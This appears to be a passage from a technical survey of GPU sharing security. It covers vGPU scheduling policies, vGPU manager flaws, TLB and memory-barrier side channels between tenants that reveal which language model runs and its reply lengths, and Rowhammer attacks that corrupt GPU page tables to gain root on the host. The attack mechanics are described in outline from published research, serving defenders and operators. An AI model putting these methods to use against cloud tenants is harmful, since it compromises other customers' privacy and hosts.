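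NVIDIA has proposed a similar design for the main Linux kernel. *Upstreaming NVIDIA vGPU Support* (KVM Forum, 2025) describes each vGPU as a virtual function that Linux manages through a VFIO driver adapted to NVIDIA's hardware. A draft of this driver, *[RFC v2 11/14] vfio/nvidia-vgpu*, adds files to each virtual function that show which vGPU types it can provide and let the operator choose one.

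Even with SR-IOV, the manager still has to assign each virtual function's memory and set the rules for sharing GPU time, because a virtual function of an NVIDIA GPU has no compute units of its own.

AMD's equivalent, MxGPU, has used SR-IOV since its first products. A host driver creates the virtual functions and divides the GPU's memory among them, and the virtual machines take turns on the compute units. AMD publishes this driver's source code, so operators can inspect more of the privileged code than they can with NVIDIA's vGPU, although the GPU's firmware remains closed.

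### Dividing the GPU's time

An operator can choose among three policies, which NVIDIA's *Changing Scheduling Behavior for Time-Sliced vGPUs and MIG-Backed, Time-Sliced vGPUs* defines:

- **Best effort**, the default, gives turns to the virtual machines that have work and lets them use time that others leave free. It guarantees no one a particular share.
- **Equal share** divides the time equally among the running vGPUs, whatever their load.
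- **Fixed share** gives each vGPU a constant fraction, based on the largest number of vGPUs of its type that the GPU can hold.

Suppose an A10 has room for four vGPUs with 6 GB each, and only two of them, A and B, are running. Their shares of GPU time are:

| Situation | Best effort | Equal share | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both have plenty of work | roughly 50% each, not guaranteed | 50% each | 25% each |
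| A has work, B is running but idle | A can use nearly 100% | A gets 50% | A gets 25% |
| B shuts down | A can use nearly 100% | A gets 100% | A gets 25% |

Fixed share leaves at least half the GPU's time unused in this example, but A's performance stays the same when the other vGPUs start, so NVIDIA's *Scheduling Policies* recommends fixed share for customers with guaranteed service levels.

Fixed shares are harder to work out when the vGPUs on a GPU differ in size. NVIDIA describes each share as proportional to the vGPU's memory, but its example gives half of an A10's time to an 8 GB vGPU and a quarter to a 4 GB one, though they have only a third and a sixth of the card's memory. An operator who sells shares of a GPU should therefore read the shares from the scheduler's logs instead of calculating them from memory sizes.

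Under equal and fixed share, a turn lasts about 2.08 milliseconds by default when the GPU has fewer than eight vGPUs, and about half as long when it has eight or more. Shorter turns suit graphics, which must produce a new frame at regular intervals, while longer turns suit CUDA programs because the GPU spends less time switching.

A vGPU's work sometimes runs past the end of its turn, so the scheduler keeps a running total of each vGPU's overrun and recovers it gradually. It divides the total by a number called the averaging factor and shortens the vGPU's next turn by the result. In one of NVIDIA's sample logs, a vGPU has a total overrun of 2.76 milliseconds, and the averaging factor is 33. The scheduler shortens the next turn by 2.76 / 33, or about 0.08 milliseconds, from 2.08 to 2.00 milliseconds.

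Equal and fixed share prevent a busy tenant from slowing down the others, but only on the engine that runs graphics and compute work. The GPU's other engines support only best effort. A policy change made with `nvidia-smi` lasts until the host restarts, and the operator has to set a driver option to make it permanent.

Under best effort, a tenant could also estimate how busy the GPU's other tenants are by measuring how long their turns last. Jin and colleagues made similar measurements and found that the lengths varied noticeably under best effort but hardly at all under the other two policies. They used this difference to work out that Azure and Vultr both use best effort.

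### What sharing costs compared with passthrough

Three tenants who each need 8 GB can share one A10 with vGPU, whereas passthrough would require three cards. Under best-effort scheduling, one tenant can also use GPU time that another leaves idle. For light or irregular workloads, sharing can save most of the hardware cost.

vGPU is less secure than passthrough because tenants share more. Every guest can send requests to the vGPU manager, a privileged program on the host, and a flaw in it may expose the other tenants. Passthrough bypasses the manager, so a guest can't attack it. With vGPU, tenants also take turns using the same compute units and caches.

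Tenants also lose some features. By default, NVIDIA turns off unified memory and its development tools on vGPUs, so an operator has to enable them for each virtual machine. Jin and colleagues found that the setting for unified memory had no effect on their own server. Unified memory also failed to start on vGPUs they rented from Azure, Vultr and Alibaba Cloud. A CUDA program that depends on it may therefore work with passthrough but fail on a vGPU.

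### Flaws in the manager

NVIDIA has recently fixed several kinds of flaw in the manager. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) describes one from July 2025 that let a malicious guest overflow a buffer on the manager's stack. The vulnerability database Vulners records two more from that month. For May 2026, Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026) lists further memory errors and locking faults, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-24201* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds access.

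| Type of flaw | Identifier or date | Worst possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| stack buffer overflow | July 2025 | code execution |
| guest access to global resources | CVE-2025-23285 | denial of service |
| guest access to GPU-wide metrics | CVE-2025-23290 | information disclosure |
| use of memory after its release | CVE-2026-24187, CVE-2026-24200 | code execution, higher privileges |
| out-of-bounds access | CVE-2026-24201 | data tampering, information disclosure |
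| leaked driver locks | CVE-2026-24182, CVE-2026-24199 | denial of service |

The flaws that might allow code execution are the most serious because the code could run on the host with the manager's privileges. An advisory from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, gives CVE-2026-24200 a severity score of 7.0. These notices describe possible attacks rather than actual ones, and they give too little detail to show how hard each flaw is to exploit.

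CVE-2025-23290 resembles the leak through NVLink performance counters, because metrics available to one virtual machine could reflect work in others. But the operator can fix this leak for everyone by updating the vGPU manager, regardless of which driver an attacker installs in their own virtual machine.

### Spying through address-translation caches

Even with an updated manager, tenants still share hardware. Time-slicing lets only one virtual machine compute at a time, but some of the GPU's internal state remains when it switches between them. This includes the contents of its translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), which cache recent translations from virtual to physical addresses. At the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Jin and colleagues showed that one virtual machine could use these caches to spy on another. Earlier researchers had attacked the same kind of cache on GPUs divided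 with MIG, where the spy and the victim could run at the same time.

The A10's last-level TLB has 256 groups of entries, called sets, which the whole GPU shares. The spy fills them during its turn, then times its memory accesses on its next turn. A slow access suggests that the victim pushed out one of the spy's entries. The spy learns how heavily the victim used each set, but not what data the victim read.

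The attacker needs to rent a virtual machine on the victim's physical GPU, but doesn't need special privileges or a software bug. A round of measurement and preparation took about 105 microseconds, and the shortest turn the researchers recorded was about one millisecond. vGPU also made the patterns easier to recognise because each GPU program used the same virtual addresses every time it ran, even when the operating system's address randomisation was on.

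The researchers ran their attacks on their own server, which they set up to resemble Azure's A10 service. The spy and the victim each had an 8 GB vGPU under the best-effort policy. The victim's virtual machine ran Windows 11.

In the first case study, the victim was hiding behind an obstacle in the shooting game *Counter-Strike 2*. The attacker, in the same match, wanted to know which of six likely hiding places the victim had chosen. The attacker moved near each one while the spy recorded two five-second samples, then compared the samples. On the Ancient map, the difference was 0.141 at the correct place and no more than 0.016 at the others. The method found the victim on all four maps the researchers tried, but they report only one hiding place per map, and they had to choose the TLB sets and a threshold for each map in advance.

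In the second case study, the victim visited websites in the Edge browser. The researchers trained a classifier on recordings of 100 sites from one virtual machine and tested it on 20 visits to each site from another.

| Result for the 100 websites | |
|---|---|
| average accuracy | 91% |
| sites identified correctly every time | 44 |
| further sites with at least 90% accuracy | 31 |
| lowest accuracy for a site | 45%, for two sites |

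Random guessing would be right 1% of the time. Many of the errors were mix-ups between similar sites, such as outlook.com and live.com, which both belong to Microsoft.

The classifier chose from 100 sites that were all in its training data, so these results don't show how accurate it would be when a user can visit any site. The victim also used the same browser as in the training data. Neither case study involved an AI model, and the attack reveals patterns of memory use but does not directly reveal a model's weights or a user's prompts.

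The researchers measured background activity on Azure and Alibaba Cloud and found very little, but they didn't spy on other customers in a public cloud. They argue that this channel is likely to be quieter in real clouds, and easier to exploit, than the CPU-based side channels in earlier studies. That is plausible, since few virtual machines share each GPU. But the GPUs may also have been quiet because other tenants were idle or absent, and the attack only works when a victim is active on the same card.

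Changing the scheduling policy probably wouldn't stop the attack, because the TLBs would still keep their contents between turns. Clearing them at every switch would be a more direct defence. NVIDIA would have to add this to its software, and each virtual machine would then have to rebuild its translations at the start of every turn. Jin and colleagues expect this to be too slow for production, but they don't measure the slowdown. They also suggest dividing the TLB among tenants or making its behaviour less predictable, both of which require new hardware. Tenants can disguise their own patterns by adding random memory accesses, but this gives the GPU extra work.

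The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA and shared their code. NVIDIA first asked them not to publish, then lifted the embargo on 21 March 2025 after deciding that the issue was not a bug. It told them that newer GPU architectures would isolate the TLBs better. NVIDIA's position is defensible if it promises only separate memory and a share of the GPU's time with vGPU, since the attack breaks neither promise. But operators who already have A10s have to give each card to a single customer if they want to close this channel between customers now.

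## Partitioning a GPU with MIG

Tenants with time-sliced vGPUs take turns on the same compute units and caches. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020, divides the hardware instead, so up to seven tenants can compute at the same time on separate parts of one GPU. MIG works with containers as well as virtual machines. Containers can also share a GPU without a hardware partition, but with much weaker isolation between tenants.

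### Time-slicing and the Multi-Process Service

In Kubernetes, a container can request GPUs only in whole numbers, so by default it occupies an entire GPU even if it needs only a tenth of one. With time-slicing, several containers each request "one GPU" but take turns on the same card. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* recommends this for work that comes in bursts, such as testing prototypes. Each program keeps its own address space, but GKE doesn't limit how much GPU memory a container can take, so one container can use up memory the others need.

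NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs run on a GPU at the same time instead of taking turns. An operator can limit each container's memory and its percentage of the GPU's threads, as Kubernetes' *GPU allocation* describes. But MPS divides the GPU only logically. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a program isn't tied to particular compute units or memory banks and only has to stay within its limits.

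NVIDIA's *Concepts*, part of its MIG guide, compares MPS with MIG. Together with Google's description of time-slicing, it gives this picture:

| | Time-slicing | MPS | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute units | all of them, in turn | shared at the same time, with optional limits | separate |
| Memory per program | no limit | optional limit | fixed |
| Caches and memory bandwidth | shared | shared | separate |
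| Can one program's fault stop the others? | no | yes | no |
| Most programs or partitions per GPU | set by the operator | 48 | 7 |

NVIDIA lists memory protection as a feature of MPS, but Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) write in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that MPS does not isolate address spaces. Google also warns that this protection has limits. This dispute and the lack of fault isolation are good reasons to use MPS only for programs that belong to the same tenant.

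Programs under MPS can also spy on each other. Miao and colleagues found that MPS leaves the GPU's video and image engines undivided, and that an unprivileged program can see how busy they are. On an RTX 3080, one program could signal to another by launching an empty GPU kernel, which raised the memory's clock speed from 405 MHz to 9,251 MHz. Any program could read the current speed. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) describes two other covert channels between MPS programs on the same compute units. The channels' usable bandwidth grew from the V100 to the A100 and again to the H100, partly because newer GPUs have more compute units for the two programs to share.

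Google advises against time-sharing in GKE Sandbox, although its general guide describes time-sharing as isolating address spaces, performance and errors. The stricter advice makes sense because operators use a sandbox for code they don't trust. Separate address spaces stop a program from reading its neighbour's data, but not from timing the caches the neighbour has just used.

### What an instance owns

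NVIDIA divides a GPU into two kinds of slice. A memory slice is about an eighth of the GPU's memory, along with the memory controllers and cache that serve it. A compute slice is about a seventh of the compute units. A GPU instance combines slices of both kinds and usually has its own copy engines and video decoders. According to Zhang, Allen and colleagues, each instance also has separate ports on the crossbar, the on-chip network between the compute units and the cache.

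An operator can divide a GPU instance further into compute instances. Each has its own compute units, but all share the GPU instance's memory, cache and engines. NVIDIA's *MIG Device Names* uses `3g.20gb` for a GPU instance with three compute slices and 20 GB of memory, and `1c.3g.20gb` for a compute instance that uses one of those slices. Tenants who don't trust each other need separate GPU instances, because compute instances in the same GPU instance compete for cache and memory bandwidth.

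Google recommends using time-slicing or MPS inside each MIG instance to keep GPUs busy. This is sensible when one tenant runs many small programs, but containers that share an instance have only the isolation of time-slicing or MPS, which is weaker than MIG's.

### Dividing an 80 GB H100

An operator can't choose any number of slices. NVIDIA offers a fixed set of profiles, and NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* lists these for the 80 GB H100, apart from a variant with extra media engines:

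| Profile | Compute slices (of 7) | Memory slices (of 8) | Most instances per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1g.10gb` | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| `1g.20gb` | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| `2g.20gb` | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| `3g.40gb` | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| `4g.40gb` | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| `7g.80gb` | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Because the GPU has seven compute slices but eight memory slices, many layouts leave something unused. Two `3g.40gb` instances take 4 + 4 = 8 memory slices but only 3 + 3 = 6 compute slices. The seventh compute slice stays idle because every instance needs at least one memory slice and none is left. Other layouts waste more, less or nothing:

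| Layout | Compute slices used | Memory slices used | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| seven `1g.10gb` | 7 | 7 | 10 GB of memory |
| two `3g.40gb` | 6 | 8 | one compute slice |
| four `1g.20gb` | 4 | 8 | three compute slices |
| one `4g.40gb` and one `3g.40gb` | 7 | 8 | nothing |

*MIG Partitioning, Placement Geometry, and Stranded Capacity* (Denneman, 2026) points out that the first layout, with seven small instances, leaves 10 GB of memory that no instance can use. NVIDIA's placement diagrams make the instances appear to fill the GPU.

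Whether an instance fits also depends on which slices are free. A `3g.40gb` instance needs four adjacent memory slices, which must be either slices 0 to 3 or slices 4 to 7. Suppose a GPU has two small instances, which occupy memory slices 1 and 5. Six memory slices and five compute slices are free, which is more than a `3g.40gb` instance needs, but each of its two possible positions contains an occupied slice. The operator has to wait for the work on one of the small instances to finish or move that work elsewhere.

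NVIDIA allows a GPU to be reconfigured only when it is idle, so operators often have to choose a layout before they know what tenants will request. A Kubernetes driver can create instances on demand, but AWS describes that feature as alpha and off by default.

### Granting one instance to one container

A container that uses a MIG instance still has to open `/dev/nvidia0`, the device file for the whole GPU, so permission to open that file doesn't determine which instance the container may use. NVIDIA's *Device Nodes and Capabilities* describes the extra device files, called capabilities, that the driver uses to check this. To run CUDA work, a process needs read access to one capability file for its GPU instance and another for its compute instance.

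The driver numbers these files in advance. Number 1 allows a process to create and destroy instances, and number 2 is for monitoring. After that, each possible GPU instance takes nine numbers, one for itself and eight for its possible compute instances. Instance 0 on the first GPU therefore has numbers 3 to 11, and instance 1 starts at 12. A container that may use only the first compute instance in GPU instance 1 needs these files:

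| Device file | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `/dev/nvidia0` | the physical GPU |
| `/dev/nvidiactl`, `/dev/nvidia-uvm` | the driver and unified memory |
| `/dev/nvidia-caps/nvidia-cap12` | GPU instance 1 |
| `/dev/nvidia-caps/nvidia-cap13` | compute instance 0 inside it |

The cgroup device controller can restrict capability files like any other device file. They have their own major number, which an operator should look up on each machine, since NVIDIA's guide gives 508 in one place and 238 in another. A filter that allows devices by default can miss these files because of their separate major number. Slurm's program, for example, would let a job open the capability files for every instance.

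An older interface used files under `/proc`. Operators protected these with ordinary file permissions and by choosing which files to mount in each container. NVIDIA has deprecated this interface in favour of the device files.

A process running as root or with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` has every MIG capability without opening any of these files. An operator who gives a container that privilege for another reason also gives it access to every MIG instance on the GPUs it can open. A flaw in the shared host driver that gives a tenant control of the kernel would also expose every instance, even if the hardware separates them well.

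### Using an instance as a vGPU

MIG also works with virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations* lists passthrough as a supported configuration. With passthrough, one tenant receives the whole GPU and can divide it among its own containers.

To divide a GPU among several tenants' virtual machines, the operator creates MIG instances on the host, and the Virtual GPU Manager presents each one to a guest as a vGPU. The guest's driver works as it does with any other vGPU, but the virtual machine has its own compute units and cache, so it doesn't wait for a turn on the GPU. MIG separates only resources on the GPU, so the IOMMU still has to keep the tenants' main memory apart.

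NVIDIA also allows several vGPUs to take turns on one MIG instance. This fits more tenants on the card, but tenants in the same instance share its compute units and caches, as on a time-sliced A10. Whether an instance hosts one vGPU or several, a flaw in the Virtual GPU Manager can still expose tenants in other instances.

### The translation cache on Ampere GPUs

NVIDIA advertises MIG instances as "fully isolated", with their own memory, cache and compute cores. In 2023, however, Zhang, Allen and colleagues found that all the instances on an Ampere GPU, the first generation with MIG, shared its last-level TLB. Jin and colleagues later exploited this cache between time-sliced vGPUs.

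A program in one instance could fill the shared TLB and slow down address translation in another, which was enough for a covert channel. The researchers tested it on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG instances:

| Condition | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| best case | up to 31 kilobits per second | about 99.8% |
| while the tenant trained a neural network | more than 25 kilobits per second | more than 99.5% |

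A covert channel needs a cooperating program on the victim's side, so it's mainly useful for getting data out of an instance where an attacker already runs code. In a preliminary test without such a program, the researchers could tell which of six machine-learning frameworks another tenant was using. They reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022 and had received no update before publishing. NVIDIA has since said it mitigated the TLB channel on Hopper, the next generation.

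### Behind Bars

In *Behind Bars*, presented at USENIX Security in August 2026, Gu, Levine and colleagues reported a leak in the second generation of MIG, which Hopper GPUs have. They put the spy and the victim in different MIG instances. Their main machine had one 80 GB H100, driver 560.35.03 and CUDA 12.6.

The researchers first checked whether a program could push another instance's data out of the L2 cache, the large cache that MIG divides. Many cache attacks, including Jin and colleagues' attack on vGPUs, depend on such evictions. Ordinary reads, writes and atomic operations in one instance never evicted data in another. Among driver operations, only ending a CUDA context did, by emptying the L2 cache of the whole GPU. Programs usually end a context only when they exit, so a spy would learn little from it. MIG therefore still blocks the usual kind of cache attack.

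The leak came from memory barriers, instructions that make earlier memory operations finish before later ones start. The researchers ran a simple counting loop in one instance and used NVIDIA's profiler to count its L2 requests. The count was about 2,000 while the other instance was idle and about 43,000 while that instance repeatedly launched GPU kernels. Almost all the extra requests were barriers. They concluded that a barrier issued in one instance triggers work in every instance's part of the cache.

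Most AI programs rarely issue barriers directly, but they cause them by launching kernels and by making CUDA calls that free, copy or fill memory. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launched about 19,000 GPU kernels.

A spy normally lacks the privileges needed to use the profiler, but Gu and colleagues found that it could instead time one type of memory read, which took about 0.7% longer on average while the other instance was launching kernels. The spy needs only an instance on the same GPU and a clock, which any GPU program can read, so the attack works without administrator rights, a software bug or data shared with the victim.

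### What the spy could learn

The timing shows when the victim launches kernels, and different models launch them in different patterns. Gu and colleagues recorded 300 three-second samples for each of 20 language models, with varying prompts, and trained a classifier to identify which model was running. It achieved an F1 score of 94.28%, while random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

The spy can also use the pattern to work out the length of a reply. A language model first processes the whole prompt, then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Launches come faster in the second stage, so the spy can see when it starts and how long it lasts. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, the researchers determined the exact number of output tokens with 97.4% accuracy for answers of 30 to 100 tokens. Prompt length was harder to measure because the model processes the whole prompt at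 once. With Llama-3.2 1B, the first stage was so short that estimating the prompt's length was very difficult.

Gu and colleagues also tested programs other than text generators:

| What the spy tried to identify | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| one of 20 language models | text generation, translation and summarisation | F1 94.28% |
| exact output length | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 97.4% accuracy |
| prompt length, to about 15 tokens | GPT-Neo 1.3B | over 90% accuracy |
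| one of five social-network graphs | graph search | F1 98.4% |
| light or heavy traffic in 50 camera images | object detection | F1 83% |
| one of 20 prompts of equal length | mixture-of-experts language model | F1 99% |

None of these attacks lets the spy read the victim's prompt, answer or model weights. In the last test, for instance, the spy chose from 20 prompts whose timing it had already recorded. The 20 language models were small, and all of them were in the training data, so a spy would probably do worse against an unfamiliar model.

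The length measurements depend on the victim processing one prompt at a time, a batch size of one. With several prompts in a batch, the spy could still see when answers finished but couldn't reliably match each length to a prompt. Gu and colleagues argue that a batch size of one is common on MIG because tenants use it for light workloads. That is plausible for someone running a personal assistant, but a company that serves many customers from one instance has good reason to use larger batches.

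Other tenants add noise. To measure this, the researchers turned the leak into a covert channel and calculated its capacity, which is the raw speed multiplied by 1 − H(e). Here e is the share of bits that arrive wrong, and H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) measures the uncertainty that the errors cause. With 11% of bits wrong, for example, H(e) is about 0.5, and half the raw speed is usable. The channel's best capacity was 1.57 kilobits per second on an otherwise quiet GPU. It fell as other workloads launched more kernels:

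| Other workloads | 1,000 launches per second | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 1.30 kilobits per second | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| two | 0.93 kilobits per second | 0.87 | 0.77 |

About half of the covert channel's capacity remained even in the noisiest test. The researchers measured the effect of noise only on the covert channel, so a busy GPU may reduce the accuracy of the language-model attacks by more or less than half. They ran every experiment on their own machines and did not try to spy on a cloud customer.

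### Other GPUs and possible defences

The attack worked equally well on an H200, which is also a Hopper GPU. On the older A100 and A30, barriers still affected other instances, but launching a kernel didn't trigger a barrier. A covert channel was therefore still possible, but the attacks on language models didn't work. A victim on an A100 might still leak information if its program often copied data between main memory and the GPU. Changing the driver or CUDA version made no difference on either generation.

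Upgrading from an A100 to an H100 closes the TLB channel, if NVIDIA's statement is correct, but opens another that reveals kernel launches. Gu and colleagues couldn't test MIG with NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode because NVIDIA had not released a driver that supported both.

Two defences have been suggested for tenants. A tenant with two instances can use one to issue barriers at random times, which hides the pattern of the real work but means paying for an extra instance. Adding the barriers to the main program would avoid that expense, but barriers slow memory access much more in their own instance than in others. A tenant can also merge many short GPU kernels into a few long ones, so that there are fewer launches to observe. This takes a lot of engineering, especially for programs that rely on NVIDIA's closed-source libraries.

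An operator can instead give each Hopper GPU to a single tenant, as with the A10. The tenant can still use MIG to divide the GPU among jobs.

The researchers told NVIDIA about the leak in June 2025, and NVIDIA lifted its embargo that October. NVIDIA gave them no details of any fix for Hopper, but said that the newer Blackwell GPUs isolate MIG instances from each other more strongly, which makes the signal harder to separate from noise. The researchers report no measurements on Blackwell, and a weaker signal could still be useful to a spy who can record for longer.

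### Hardware outside the partitions

All MIG instances on a GPU use the same PCIe connection. Miao and colleagues showed that the instances share its bandwidth dynamically, so a program can detect another instance's transfers by timing its own. They reported this to NVIDIA in February 2024. Gu and colleagues consider this kind of attack noisier than theirs, since other PCIe devices can disturb it. It also requires a victim that moves a lot of data over PCIe, such as a training job or a model too large for its instance. A model that fits in GPU memory uses PCIe very little while it answers prompts.

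*PAGE404* (2026) attacks GPU isolation through hardware-assisted page migration, which moves memory pages between the GPU and the host. It cites a study of side channels between MIG instances that use competition over page faults.

Even giving each tenant a separate GPU doesn't prevent every leak. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a leak between GPUs that had no NVLink connection but used the same host's memory. An unprivileged spy could estimate the lengths of a language model's answers, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the estimated and true lengths. When refusals were systematically shorter than other answers, the spy could also detect them with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%.

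That attack needs a steady flow of data from the GPU to main memory. The attacker also has to detect where one request ends and the next begins, and this failed for about a third of newly started victim programs. Placing tenants on separate memory controllers in the host nearly eliminated the signal. No MIG setting can reduce this leak, but a cloud operator can do so by choosing where to place each tenant.

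AMD's MI300X has a partition mode called CPX that resembles MIG. Gu and colleagues had no AMD GPU to test, but they sent AMD their findings. After investigating internally, AMD told them it planned to advise customers to keep following established practices against side-channel attacks. AMD didn't say in that reply whether barriers or similar operations cross CPX partitions, so operators shouldn't assume that CPX isolates tenants better than MIG does.

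## Bit-flip attacks on GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks can change a neighbouring workload's data by disturbing the memory chips themselves, whereas timing a shared cache only reveals information about that workload. On some NVIDIA cards with GDDR6, a type of memory made for graphics cards, researchers have used Rowhammer to take over the host from an unprivileged CUDA program.

### How a flipped bit defeats a page table

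DRAM, the kind of chip used for both main memory and GPU memory, stores each bit as an electrical charge. The bits are in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any of it. Each opening drains a little charge from nearby rows. The memory controller restores the charge in every row at regular intervals, at least every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6. If a program opens the same rows often enough before the next restore, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. The program never accesses that bit, so access permissions don't protect it.

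In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues found that a flip took a median of around 11,000 row openings on most of the cards they tested. A bank, which is a section of a memory chip, can open a row about every 47 nanoseconds, or about 680,000 times in 32 milliseconds. Memory makers therefore add a countermeasure that detects rows a program opens unusually often and restores their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers get past it by opening many other rows as decoys.

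The most valuable targets are page tables, which the GPU uses to translate each program's addresses and keep programs out of each other's memory. NVIDIA GPUs store these tables in GPU memory. Each entry contains a physical page number and a field that shows whether the page is in GPU memory or main memory. In one common format, the page number starts at bit 8 of the entry, and flipping that bit moves the address by 4 KB. Flipping bit 20, which is 12 places higher, moves it by 4 KB × 2¹² = 16 MB.

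If the altered page table entry points to another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can edit that table like ordinary data and gain access to all of the GPU's memory. Most bit flips are in the wrong place for this, and Hu and colleagues could use only 9.2% of theirs.

### Four attacks and the settings they needed

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first Rowhammer attack to flip bits in GPU memory. It produced eight flips across four memory banks on an RTX A6000, a workstation card. One flip in another user's neural network cut its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The attack could corrupt data on the GPU but did not give the attacker control of anything.

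Three attacks presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy went further by corrupting the GPU's page tables: *GDDRHammer* (Hu et al.), *GeForge* (Wan, Guo et al.) and *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan et al.).

| Attack | Card | Memory | IOMMU | Error correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | not involved | off | damage to another user's model |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | off | off | read and write access to all GPU and host memory |
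| GeForge | RTX 3060, with flips also on an RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | off | off | read and write access to all GPU and host memory |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | on | off | access to all GPU memory and root on the host |

Hu and colleagues found bit flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s, with an average of 1,032 per gigabyte. Once they had a suitable flip, their attack took about a minute. GeForge also caused flips on a common desktop card, the RTX 3060. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* gives GeForge's totals as 1,171 flips on that card and 202 on an RTX A6000.

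The settings in the table are realistic for workstations. GDDR6 cards have error correction off by default, and Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes a report that the IOMMU is also off by default in BIOS settings. An operator who uses passthrough should already have turned the IOMMU on, but one who runs only containers may never have needed to.

GPUBreach also demonstrates two attacks that a tenant can carry out without leaving the GPU. In the first, the researchers read secret encryption keys that another program kept in GPU memory for less than a millisecond, and they recovered the full key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. In the second, they changed a single instruction in the GPU code of a mathematics library that AI models use, which reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The models' weights stayed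 intact, so an integrity check on them would not have detected the change.

### Why the IOMMU did not stop GPUBreach

The driver and the GPU exchange messages through buffers in main memory, so the host has to map those buffers in the IOMMU. Normally only privileged parts of the GPU, such as its control processor, write to them. Once the attackers controlled the page tables, their GPU kernel could write to the buffers too. The IOMMU allowed these writes because the GPU had permission to use that memory.

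The driver then used the data there without checking it. Each message from the control processor includes the number of queue slots it fills, and the driver copies that many slots into a buffer that holds 16. The researchers forged a larger number, so the driver copied past the end of the buffer and overwrote adjacent pointers. This let them write to kernel memory and become root. Lin and colleagues found dozens of other places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them.

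The attacker also needs a suitable bit flip, which took about three hours to find on average, and has to know certain kernel addresses. The researchers assumed that a separate side channel would reveal the addresses.

The driver's flaw doesn't depend on the card. The final stage worked with driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. It also worked on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, where the researchers simulated the flips because they couldn't produce real ones. Any other attack that gives a program control of the GPU's page tables could therefore use the same flaw to reach the host.

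NVIDIA could close this route by having the driver copy each message to private memory and check its size before using it. The researchers reported the attack in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. Their paper doesn't mention a driver fix.

### GPUThor and error correction

In 2025, NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. GDDR6 workstation cards appear to store one check byte for each 16-byte block of data. The code can correct one flipped bit per block and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error at a different bit, so the card "corrects" that fourth bit and reports success. Earlier attacks produced so few flips that two rarely, if ever, fell in the same block.

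*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) describes a more intense attack. With ECC off, it produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Ampere cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000). The best earlier result in the paper's comparison was 758. Taking over an A6000 took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's access pattern, most of it spent looking for a usable flip, and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor.

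In four banks on each card, they found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. They then turned ECC on, but only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three cards didn't allow it. Four banks of the A6000 produced 94 double errors and one triple error:

| Flips in one 16-byte block | What the card did | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| one | corrected it | nothing |
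| two | reported an error and stopped all GPU programs about 10 milliseconds later | a crash, or root on the host if the IOMMU was off |
| three | changed a fourth bit and carried on | root on the host, even with the IOMMU on |

Ten milliseconds was enough because the changes that gave the attacker root access took less than one millisecond and persisted after the GPU crashed. Of the 94 double errors, 26 were in usable positions, as was the triple error. Finding such errors without causing a crash took about four days, and the rest of the attack took less than two minutes.

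The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* claims that the attack gives root access on all four cards with ECC enabled. The GPUThor paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The A5000 is probably vulnerable too, since both triple flips in the tests without ECC occurred there, but the evidence for the A4000 and A4500 is weaker. The evidence for the route that works with both ECC and the IOMMU enabled is one triple error on one card. This shows that the two settings together do not guarantee protection, but it is little evidence of how often an attacker would succeed.

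Crashing the card is much easier. The A6000 had an uncorrectable error after about 1.02 hours of attack on average. Lin and colleagues cite a recovery time of 0.3 hours for a cloud machine, so an attacker could keep it out of service about 23% of the time, or 0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3). The damage can also be lasting, because the card permanently replaces the affected row with a spare after each such error, and each bank has only eight spares. The A6000 reached its ninth error in one bank within 18 hours, which made it eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's policy on defective products.

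### GDDR6 cards and data-centre GPUs

All the flips in these papers occurred on Ampere cards with GDDR6. NVIDIA's larger data-centre GPUs, such as the A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips next to the processor. GPUThor tested its patterns on one HBM card, an A30, and found no flips. It also found none on the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 or on several Ada workstation cards, and Hu and colleagues found none on eight Ada cards.

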